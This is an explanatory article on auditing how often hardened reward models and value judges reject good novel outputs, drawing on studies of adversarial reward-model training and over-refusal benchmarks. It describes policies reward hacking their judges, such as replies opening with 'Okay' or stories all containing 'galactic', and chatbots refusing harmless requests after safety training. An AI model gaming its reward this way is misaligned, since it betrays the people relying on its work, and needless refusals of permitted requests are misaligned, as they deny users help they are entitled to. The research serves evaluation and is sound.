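# Measuring how often hardened value judges reject good novel outcomes

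## What a hardened value judge is and what counts as a false rejection

A value judge is a language model that scores answers, plans or proposals by how much people would approve of them after learning the relevant facts and having some time to think. Developers use these judges when no program can check the work. A unit test can check whether code runs, and an answer key can check a sum, but neither can determine whether a counselling reply helps or a plan for a city is good. People could score such work, but training a language model takes far more verdicts than they can supply, so developers use another model instead.

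The usual stand-in is a reward model, a model trained on human preferences to give each output a numerical score. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit the model so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The model therefore predicts the choices annotators made while labelling, which are a rougher standard than approval on reflection.

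The policy is the model whose outputs the judge scores. In a common training scheme, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the training step makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Over many repetitions, this pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score. If some answers score higher than their real quality warrants, the policy tends to find them, which researchers call reward hacking. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats the policy as an adversary of the reward model.

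In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model built from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward score kept climbing over 200 training steps, but the counselling model's score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated support conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

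### How developers harden a judge

A hardened judge is one that developers have retrained, or given added penalties, so that policies can no longer win high scores with bad outputs.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) hardens a judge by retraining it, using a method called Adv-RM. The method trains a separate policy to write answers that fool the judge, R₁, and uses a second reward model, R₂, for comparison. If an answer scores higher on R₁ than the starting model's average answer to the same prompt, its reward is R₁ − λR₂, with λ set well above 1. The reward is therefore highest for answers that R₁ scores high and R₂ scores very low. Adv-RM keeps only the answers for which the disagreement between the two models is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the norm for ordinary answers. It pairs each one with an ordinary answer of above-average score,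 labels the ordinary answer "preferred" and the attack "rejected", adds about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, and trains the judge again from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working.

Adv-RM found real failures in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on the three models. Policies could also train on a hardened judge for about three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

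Good novel answers are at risk of being mislabelled because no person checks the new training pairs. Bukharin and colleagues base the "rejected" label on the assumption that answers far from the training data depart from the expert responses and are therefore "likely to be low quality". Their figures only partly support this. Disagreement between the two models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. The attacking policy had been optimised for answers that R₂ scores very low, so the strong correlation there is little evidence about an unusual answer from a policy that was doing the task well. If some of the unconfirmed pairs (roughly a fifth of those for two of the models) are typical of what enters the training data, the judge also learns to mark down answers that were no worse than the ordinary ones.

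Baldo and colleagues harden by penalty instead. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and changes the reward:

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of listed behaviours that the reply shows)

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores, looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones, and adds at most one new behaviour to the list of penalised behaviours. A smaller model checks every output against the list. Behaviours that no longer appear are removed. By the end of training, the counselling policy scored 3.80 on MindEval, against 3.37 without penalties, and the story-writing policy improved by a similar amount on its own benchmark.

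So the penalties work on average, but Baldo and colleagues say in a footnote that a penalised behaviour need not be a fault in any single reply. Opening with "Okay" is harmless once and becomes a problem only when most replies do it. The model that applies the penalty reads one reply and its conversation at a time, so it cannot tell whether "Okay" is being overused across replies.

In an invented example, four replies to the same patient have correct reward-model scores of 1.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The mean is 0.8, so training makes the first reply more likely. Now suppose the first reply opens with "Okay" and its score drops to 0.6 as a result. The mean drops to 0.675, so training makes the first reply less likely, even though it is still the best of the four. This is a false rejection, which means the judge rejects a good outcome or scores it too low to be chosen.

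The list for short stories raises the same worry, and its penalties bear more closely on novelty. It includes "World-as-metaphor for human emotion" and "Echoed prompt-line as refrain", which, judging by their titles, are devices that good writers use. The instructions for proposing penalties guard against this by calling for descriptions narrow enough that a normal, high-quality reply would not trigger them, and by favouring an empty list over a penalty on real quality. It is unknown how often good replies still lose points, because the published results track average benchmark scores and how common each behaviour is, and neither measure separates out the good replies that were penalised.

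Hardening also tends to continue once it has begun. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on about 15,000 new pairs drawn from the behaviours they had found. Its accuracy on held-out preferences barely changed (78.48% to 78.61%), and the policy then exploited mostly different weaknesses. A developer in that position will probably add more penalties, and each new penalty might also apply to good outcomes.

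Another family of methods penalises unfamiliar answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a measure of how atypical an answer looks from its score. They criticise an earlier method by Huang and colleagues as "overly conservative in practice" because, they say, it blocks answers that are truly better but slightly unusual. Those would be false rejections. Their evidence is indirect. The earlier method rarely beat plain selection with a well-chosen number of candidates, but nobody counted the good answers it blocked.

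However, hardening need not make a judge much less accurate overall. Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models against several kinds of attack at once, and average accuracy on two preference benchmarks fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. The judge that Bukharin and colleagues hardened scored 84.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 83.3% for the original. But these are averages over all kinds of answers, and they would look much the same if the judge had become worse at a small class of unusual ones. No one appears to have published a measurement of exactly that error in a hardened value judge, so the evidence has to come from related problems.

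### Two error rates that people confuse

Every outcome is good or bad, and the judge accepts or rejects it. That gives four cases.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Bad outcome** | false acceptance (a successful exploit) | correct rejection |

Developers harden a judge to stop it from accepting bad outcomes (the lower-left cell). The question is how many more good outcomes it rejects as a result (the upper-right cell), and that count can be turned into a rate in two ways.

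The false rejection rate is the share of good outcomes that the judge rejects, P(reject | good). The false omission rate is the share of rejected outcomes that are good, P(good | reject). Both have the same numerator, the number of good outcomes rejected, but they can differ widely, as two invented cases show.

| | Research ideas, few of them good | Chat replies, most of them good |
|---|---|---|
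| Items judged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good items | 20 | 900 |
| Items the judge rejects | 960 | 30 |
| Good items among the rejects | 12 | 18 |
| False rejection rate | 12/20 = 60% | 18/900 = 2% |
| False omission rate | 12/960 = 1.25% | 18/30 = 60% |

The judge of research ideas rejects most of the good ones. But almost 99% of the ideas it rejects deserved rejection, so someone who reads through them may well conclude that the judge is working properly. The judge of chat replies rejects only one good reply in fifty, even though most of the replies it rejects are good.

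The link between the rates is Bayes' rule. If g is the share of all items that are good, F the false rejection rate, and C the share of bad items that the judge rejects, then

false omission rate = gF / (gF + (1 − g)C).

When g is small, the false omission rate is small almost regardless of F. Good novel outcomes are likely to be rare, so a low false omission rate is only weak evidence that the judge seldom rejects them. The rate is still useful for estimating how much reading it takes to recover a good idea. At 1.25%, a reader must go through 80 rejects on average to find one. (The worked audit covers the difficulties of estimating either rate from a sample.) An unhardened judge makes false rejections too, so the harm done by hardening is measured by the increase in the false rejection rate from before to after.

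A false rejection is called a "false positive" in work on refusals, where a model turns down harmless requests, because the "positive" finding there is harm. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "good" will call the same error a false negative. The name for the share of good items among the rejects also depends on the convention. When harm is the positive finding, that share is the false discovery rate.

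### What "good", "novel" and "rejected" mean in an audit

Nobody can look up approval on reflection, so every study uses a substitute for it. Bukharin and colleagues use a "gold" reward "meant to capture the reward induced by human values". In their synthetic experiments, this reward comes from another reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Their own attack succeeded against three reward models, including this one, which was the one that rewarded gibberish. Human experts are a better standard, but they can disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite work in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating model replies, even with a shared and calibrated scoring guide.

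Unfamiliar outcomes make this harder, because a first reaction to something strange may change on reflection. A quick rating by annotators is therefore not enough. An audit needs a vetted set, a collection of outcomes that people other than the judge's makers have established to be good. The auditor has to say how they established this, for example by expert argument or by later results. The vetters may share the judge's blind spots, a problem large enough to need its own treatment.

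An answer can be novel relative to the judge's training data, to what the policy usually writes, or to everything in the field, and these are different properties. Adv-RM measures unfamiliarity as disagreement between reward models. Yu and colleagues train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, and use the size of its error instead. Both measures respond to odd form as readily as to new ideas. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a school problem about laundry, the penalty for unfamiliarity moves an answer from first place among 1,000 candidates to 996th. That answer was long-winded, wrong and missing the required format, so demoting it was correct, but its unfamiliarity was not the kind of novelty that people worry value judges will reject.

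The novelty metric, which measures how far an item departs from what came before, should also come from outside the judge. If the judge subtracts an unfamiliarity score and the auditor sorts items by that same score, novel items will score low by construction, and the audit will only show that the judge applies this penalty. With an independent metric, the auditor can usefully compare the false rejection rate for novel good items with the rate for familiar good items of similar quality.

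What counts as rejection depends on how developers use the score. Sometimes they discard every answer that scores below a threshold, and an auditor then needs only the good answer and its score. More often, the judge ranks several candidates and developers keep only the top one. A good answer can then lose without the judge making an error, since the winner may have been better. Tamber and colleagues define a failure of a reward model as a case where a rejected text outscores the chosen one. Similarly, a false rejection is a case where a good novel answer scores below a worse one. To use this definition, an auditor needs to pair each good answer with one known to be worse, and the result will depend on how much worse it is. Scoring below a group's average is a poor criterion on its own, because even if all sixteen answers in a training group are good, some will still fall below the mean.

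### How a 2022 study checked the cost of a strict classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured the downsides of strictness. They hardened a classifier for a much simpler quality than human approval, with "good" meaning only free of injury. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and the classifier rejected any proposal that seemed to injure a character.

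The classifier was hardened in rounds. Contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier missed, a larger language model paraphrased them, and contractors then produced more with an editing tool that suggested word swaps. Each batch was added to the training data. By the end, a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13.

To decide how strict the filter should be, the team asked raters to compare pairs of completions and estimated how often they would prefer the filtered system's output to the unfiltered system's. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. The team chose the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 48%, which meant discarding anything with an injury score above roughly 0.2%. A direct check on 5,000 prompts then gave preference rates between 49.2% and 49.6%, suggesting that the strict threshold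 barely reduced quality.

The same classifiers rejected about a quarter of all harmless sentences. The test set held 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The final classifier missed two of those and rejected about 23,900 of the harmless snippets, a false rejection rate of 24.5%. Its false omission rate, the share of its rejections that were mistakes, was about 91%. The strict threshold caused these errors. Hardening did not, at least on ordinary text, since the false rejection rate was 25.5% before any adversarial training.

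Both findings can be true because the generator could always try again. If the classifier discards a harmless sentence, the next draw produces another about as good, and the raters compare only what passes the filter. A rare good item has no such replacement. Suppose that one completion in 1,000 is exceptional, that raters would always prefer it, and that the filter removes every one. The filtered system's preference rate then falls from 50% to 49.95%. The study's confidence interval was about 0.7 percentage points on either side, so the loss would be too small to detect. By the same calculation, a filter could remove every exceptional completion up to a frequency of about one in 70 before the drop matched that margin. Preference votes also don't measure how much better the lost item was, because a masterpiece and a slightly neater sentence each count as one win.

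*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that for some prompts the classifier rejected all 100 attempts, leaving the story without a continuation. This happened for 4 prompts in 5,000 before hardening and 13 after the last round. Average quality held steady, so it may have hidden this change. The counts are too small to rely on, but an audit of false rejections would track counts like these. The same version also warns that the small loss of quality may be specific to this task.

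In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, lead author dmz (2022) was more critical of the project. The post suggests that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attackers' sentences, without becoming more robust elsewhere. If so, the classifier might also reject harmless sentences with the same signs, although the post does not test for that.

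A failed experiment in the earlier version's appendix is also relevant to Adv-RM. The team tried to train a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, hoping to find injuries that one of them had missed. Often the snippet was harmless and the classifier that rejected it was wrong, though the team kept no careful figures on how often. Adv-RM treats the same sort of disagreement, where one model scores an answer high and the other scores it low, as grounds for labelling the answer bad.

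## Harmless requests that look harmful: false refusals after safety training

Researchers have measured false rejection most thoroughly in chatbots that refuse harmless requests. A model that safety training has taught not to explain how to kill a person may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. This error is usually called false refusal or over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 80,000 prompts for testing it, defines it as a refusal "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible".

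Researchers measure false refusals by sending each model the same list of harmless requests that look harmful and counting the refusals. Every request is harmless, so the refusal rate is a false rejection rate.

### Counting refusals on a fixed list

The first test set built to measure false refusals was *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 96% of XSTest's safe prompts but also complied with 69% and 78% of the requests in two sets of harmful ones. An audit of a value judge also needs bad outcomes, because a judge that accepts everything never makes a false rejection.

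Röttger and colleagues blame false refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words. Searching for "I'm sorry" would miss some refusals. For example, one version of Llama 2 called questions about how to smash a ball or hammer in a tack "not meaningful" and left them unanswered.

Many replies also fall between an answer and a refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, sort replies into three kinds:

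- direct refusal
- safe partial compliance, which acknowledges a safety concern and leaves out harmful content but still engages with the request
- full compliance

For harmless prompts, the "useful safety rate" is the share of replies that comply fully or partially, so the gap between it and the compliance rate is roughly the share of partial answers. Llama-3.1-405B had a compliance rate of 56% and a useful safety rate of 75%, so about 18% of its replies were partial answers and a quarter were refusals. For the Phi-4 models, the gap was 30 to 40 percentage points.

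Value judges need a similar distinction, because a penalty can lower a good story's score and still leave it in first place. An auditor who records drops in score as well as losses of first place can see the error growing before it changes which story the judge picks.

### What happens as safety training increases

Kim and Kim varied the amount of safety training directly. They started from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers, plus a set of harmful requests with refusals.

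Most refusals in such data combine a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim edited the refusals into versions with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. A rationale-only reply still withholds the harmful information. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on rationale-only refusals replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

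They then raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. Each "harmful" column gives the results for two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, in that order.

| Safety examples | Statement only: XSTest safe prompts | Statement only: harmful prompts | Rationale only: XSTest safe prompts | Rationale only: harmful prompts |
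|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 3%, 2% | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| 512 | 32% | 0%, 0% | 75% | 2%, 4% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 1%, 0% | 71% | 3%, 1% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 1%, 0% | 70% | 2%, 0% |

When the safety examples contained only refusal statements, using eight times as many cut compliance with safe prompts by two-thirds. Compliance with harmful prompts fell by only two percentage points, because it was already close to zero. When the examples contained only rationales, compliance with safe prompts stayed near 70%, so the number of safety examples can't explain the drop by itself. On four tougher sets of harmful prompts, which include disguised requests, the rationale-only model complied 20% of the time after 256 examples, compared with 25% for the statement-only model, so it wasn't simply more lenient.

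Llama fell the most of the four models. Over the same range, the statement-only versions of Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 lost between 10 and 15 points on XSTest's safe prompts. Training on rationales did not fully prevent these losses. Qwen2.5 trained only on rationales fell from 65% to 54%, as large a drop as the statement-only version's, though it started much higher.

The grading makes the refusal problem look worse than it is. Kim and Kim's grading model counts any disclaimer or ethical caution on a safe prompt as a refusal, even when a full answer follows, but on harmful prompts it counts an answer after a disclaimer as compliance. The 16% figure therefore doesn't mean that Llama flatly refused the other 84%. Comparisons between training amounts are more reliable because the grading rule stays the same, although part of the trend could be a rise in warnings rather than refusals.

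Kim and Kim think a stock statement does so much damage because a fixed opening encourages the model to link surface features of a request directly to a stock reply. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. In another test, they attached refusal statements only to the roughly 51 training examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The effect also reached beyond the chosen word, since compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 42%.

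The same thing could happen in a hardened judge. Adv-RM's training pairs mark an attack as "rejected" without giving a reason, much like bare refusal statements. The judge may learn to reject the attacks' style, as Redwood's injury classifier may have done. A reward model that outputs only a number cannot give a reason, but a judge that writes a critique before scoring can. Training such a judge on reasons might reduce false rejections, but this is a guess, since Kim and Kim did not train judges.

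Their design is easier to apply to value judges than their result. Developers often harden judges in rounds, so an auditor can save the judge after each round, run every saved version on the same good and bad outcomes, and plot the share of good outcomes rejected and the share of bad outcomes accepted. A paired before-and-after test shows the total increase in false rejections, while the two curves also show when further hardening stopped helping. With bare statements, Llama answered practically none of the harmful prompts after 512 examples, yet going from 512 to 2,048 halved its compliance with safe ones.

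An auditor should include the unhardened judge, because the series starts at 256 safety examples and doesn't show how the models would have behaved with none. The mix of training data also changed if the 1,024 ordinary instructions stayed fixed, with safety examples growing from 20% of the data to 67%. The auditor should therefore train another copy of the judge with the same number of extra ordinary comparisons in place of the attacks, to help separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of more training.

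### Why old test sets stop working

The same trade-off appears across finished models. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new test prompts instead of reusing a fixed list. To test over-refusal, it has a language model write harmless questions close to the safety boundary, using material from Wikipedia. Automatic checks remove unsuitable questions, and the selection favours those on which models disagree. Two annotators independently read 200 of the resulting prompts, and both judged 198 harmless.

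Models that refused more of the new harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the new harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The published scores for 20 of the 24 models produce that figure. Including the other four, all Gemma 3 models, lowers it to about 0.77.

The correlation between safety and false refusals is strong, but there are exceptions. Claude 4.5 handled 93.2% of the harmful prompts safely and answered 96.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B handled 99.1% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 83.9% of the harmless ones. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than Kim and Kim's experiment that safety training causes false refusals. It suggests, however, that the problem extends beyond small models trained in a laboratory.

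XSTest ranked the models very differently from the new over-refusal test. Deniz and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between XSTest and the new test, τ was −0.163, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between OR-Bench and the new test, it was 0.596, meaning that about 80% of pairs came out in the same order.

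One likely reason is that XSTest has become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran public test sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of FalseReject's. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so each model refused between one and seven of them, and a few prompts decide the ranking. Developers may also have trained on the prompts, which have been public since 2023. If so, a low refusal rate shows that the model has learned these prompts, but it may still refuse similar ones.

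XSTest scores may still reflect a real difference between models. Deniz and colleagues also looked at ten models on HELM Safety, a separate public leaderboard that includes XSTest. Models with better XSTest scores there did worse on the new harmful prompts (τ = −0.511), as the trade-off would predict. HELM averages XSTest into the same safety score as tests of harmful requests, so a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. An audit of a judge should therefore report its two error rates separately.

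Age alone doesn't make a fixed test set useless, since OR-Bench is also fixed and public, yet its results agree with those of SSP-Bench. But that agreement may partly reflect a shared style, because language models wrote the prompts for both. For testing a hardened judge, it is safest to keep a fixed set for comparing versions and add new, unpublished items to each test. If false rejections become less common on the old items but not on the new ones, the judge has probably learned the old items.

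### Ordinary traffic and rare requests

A refusal rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt for FalseReject only if at least one model in a pool refused it. On average, the models they compared refused 40% of the prompts in FalseReject, 12% in XSTest and 6% in OR-Bench. A high rate on prompts selected this way shows that false refusals happen and helps compare models, but it doesn't show how often users encounter them.

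On a hard subset of OR-Bench, Jordan found that most of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from the provider's separate classifier, which can block an exchange regardless of how the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and that a newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

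A rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000, and for most users that is very good. It says little about rare requests. Suppose that one harmless query in 10,000 belongs to some unusual but valuable kind, and that a filter refuses every one of them. In a million harmless queries:

| | Queries | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare kind | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 400 | 0.04% |
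| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

If the filter refused only ten of the 100 rare queries, the overall rate would be 0.041%. Hardening could therefore raise the rejection rate for rare queries from 10% to 100% while raising the overall rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The overall false refusal rate limits how high the rate can be for any one kind of request. If the overall rate is *F* and a kind makes up a share *s* of harmless traffic, the false refusal rate for that kind can be at most *F/s*. When *F* is 0.05%, a kind that makes up 1% of harmless traffic can have a false refusal rate of at most 5%. If a kind makes up one in 2,000 harmless requests or fewer, a model could refuse all of them without the overall rate exceeding 0.05%.

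*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues at Applied Scientific Intelligence, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests. The requests came in groups of three, which applied the same task to a benign target, a borderline one and a "dual-use" one, meaning one with possible harmful uses. The benign targets were human proteins with no biosecurity flag. The models refused 20.0% of the benign requests, and three models refused more than half. Such requests are presumably a tiny part of ordinary chatbot traffic, so a provider could refuse many of them and still report a very low overall refusal rate.

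Weidener and colleagues also avoided FalseReject's selection problem by choosing benign targets with a rule based on public databases and fixing the prompts before testing any model. An auditor of a value judge can do the same by defining the class of good novel outcomes without looking at the judge's scores and reporting the false rejection rate for that class alone.

### From refused requests to rejected outcomes

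A similar test for a hardened judge would use good answers that share surface features with known exploits. The counselling judge that Baldo and colleagues studied could be tested on excellent replies that open with "Okay", and the story judge on fine stories that use the setting as a metaphor for a character's feelings. Each good answer would need a bad counterpart with the same feature, so that a judge could not pass by ignoring the feature. The test would show whether hardening had taught the judge to reject the feature itself.

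XSTest and its successors leave out much of what matters for novelty because they test whether a model will attempt a request, while a value judge scores finished work. A harmless request can still get a poor answer, so a low false refusal rate is no evidence that a model can recognise a good answer.

The requests are also familiar. People often ask how to kill a program or blow up a balloon, and models refuse because the wording resembles a known harm. A new kind of plan may resemble neither the exploits nor the good answers in a judge's training data. Its score then depends on how the judge treats unfamiliar inputs in general, which a set of harmless requests that look harmful doesn't test.

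Finally, these labels are easy to get right. Most people can quickly tell that a question about a Python process is harmless, and even near the safety boundary, Deniz and colleagues' annotators agreed on 99% of the prompts they checked. By contrast, a specialist may need hours to decide whether an unusual research proposal is good, and another specialist may disagree.

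## Proposals vetted by experts: the TASTE benchmark

Two experts who read the same research proposals can disagree so often that one expert's preferences barely predict the other's. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases where expert opinion is firm enough to test a model against, and built *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. In each pair, an experienced researcher scored one proposal clearly higher, and a model is right if it picks the same one.

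### How TASTE turned opinions into labels

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have prompted it. The team discarded weak questions, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 new proposals for each question and narrowed them to three, using its own ratings and the drafts' similarity to the human-written proposals. Finally, all 135 proposals were rewritten in the same short format.

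Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (comparable to a full-time alignment researcher's) and recording weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of solo work and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

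Two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often they agreed about proposals for the same question. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
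| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, combines discussion with the confidence filter. Without the filter, agreement went from 53% before discussion to 49% after. The 68% applies only to strongly confident judgements, which made up about a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement among those was already 59% before discussion. With 70 comparisons before and 58 after, the nine-point rise is within sampling error, so it is uncertain how much discussion added.

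The last filter required a gap of at least two points between the two scores. On proposals for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. To get more, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals that answered different questions, if the same researcher had scored both with strong confidence. That gave 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

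Other researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one outside score for each proposal, often from different people. Agreement was 83% in cases where one other researcher had scored both, but these cover only 50 pairs. The labels also depend heavily on a few people, since two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 and four supplied none.

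### How well models predicted the experts

Of the 19 models in the original study, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%.

A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of attempts. If 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one reached 60% would be roughly even, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of skill. However, its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

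Newer models were not reliably better. Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, and Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored lower. The benchmark is small, so the difference could be noise.

These results don't show that models lack research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on what the experiments achieve. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That model could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas a judge in TASTE sees only a plan. Models may be worse at judging plans than at designing experiments, or the expert labels in TASTE may be too noisy for any judge to predict well.

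The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 chose correctly only 31% of the time. Hiding the question raised this to 47%, and five leading models improved by 17 percentage points on average. An unusual proposal may be good because it replaces the question with a better one, and a judge with this bias would tend to mark it down.

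The second pattern concerns novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer relative to the existing literature. The experts tended to prefer the proposals that the models picked as newer, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. The models' own preferences had almost no correlation with these picks (−0.22 to 0.12). The models could apparently identify a kind of novelty that experts valued, but they gave it little or no weight when choosing between proposals.

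That is a different failing from penalizing novelty, though it could still lead a judge to reject good novel work. The evidence is limited because models rated the novelty and the same proposals recur across pairs. The result is also somewhat surprising, since experts can themselves be biased against novelty, which studies of grant review measure directly.

### Why a TASTE error is not yet a false rejection

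A model that picks the wrong proposal in a TASTE pair ranks the better proposal below the worse one. This resembles a false rejection by a judge that ranks candidates, except that the better proposal may be neither good nor novel. For example, it may have scored 3 against the other's 1, and a 3 stands for the sort of idea a research fellow might suggest over lunch. Only eight of the 50 proposals in the benchmark scored 4 or 5.

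The proposals are also less novel than they could have been. Baig and colleagues chose drafts partly for their similarity to existing human proposals, and acknowledge that this "reduces novelty against the human work". They also told the drafting model that "Novelty has no intrinsic value." These were sensible choices for testing judgement on high-quality proposals.

Opus 4.6 discarded 77 of every 80 drafts before any expert read them. If it undervalues a certain kind of unusual idea, good examples of that kind never reached the experts, so an audit based on the benchmark can't detect the error.

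Finally, TASTE tests general-purpose models and does not compare a judge before and after hardening. A developer could run both versions of a judge on the 92 pairs, but a drop in accuracy would not show whether the new errors were mainly on unusual proposals.

### What filtering for agreement removes

An audit needs reliable labels, and TASTE shows how hard they are to get. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with model-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the apparent tie mostly reflects noise.

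The filters fix much of this, but they probably also exclude some unusual proposals. Researchers are most likely to feel strongly confident about topics they know well, and less likely to when a proposal combines distant fields or depends on an untested guess about how a technique will work.

Suppose that 80 of 100 good proposals are familiar and 20 are unusual. Experts are strongly confident about 40% of the familiar ones but only 10% of the unusual ones, so a filter that requires strong confidence keeps 32 familiar proposals and two unusual ones. If a judge rejects 10% of familiar good proposals and 60% of unusual ones, its overall false rejection rate is 20%. On the filtered set, the expected rate is about 13%, and two unusual proposals are far too few to reveal that the judge rejects 60% of them. The filtered set could understate the overall rate by even more, because the unusual proposals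 that survive are probably the ones whose merit is easiest to see.

TASTE keeps some contested pairs because its filters use one researcher's confidence and scores and don't require others to agree. In 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparison scores from other researchers went against the label. Fable 5 matched the label on 56% of those pairs, compared with 64% of the 63 pairs where the others agreed with the label. Kimi K3 matched it on 56% and 57%, respectively. Sixteen pairs are too few to say whether models do worse on contested pairs.

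A much larger collection of ratings suggests that they do. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Language models, reward models and models acting as judges tracked human ratings less well when answers were of similar overall quality but people differed on which they preferred. If the same holds for proposals, a test set that leaves out contested items will make a judge look more accurate than it is.

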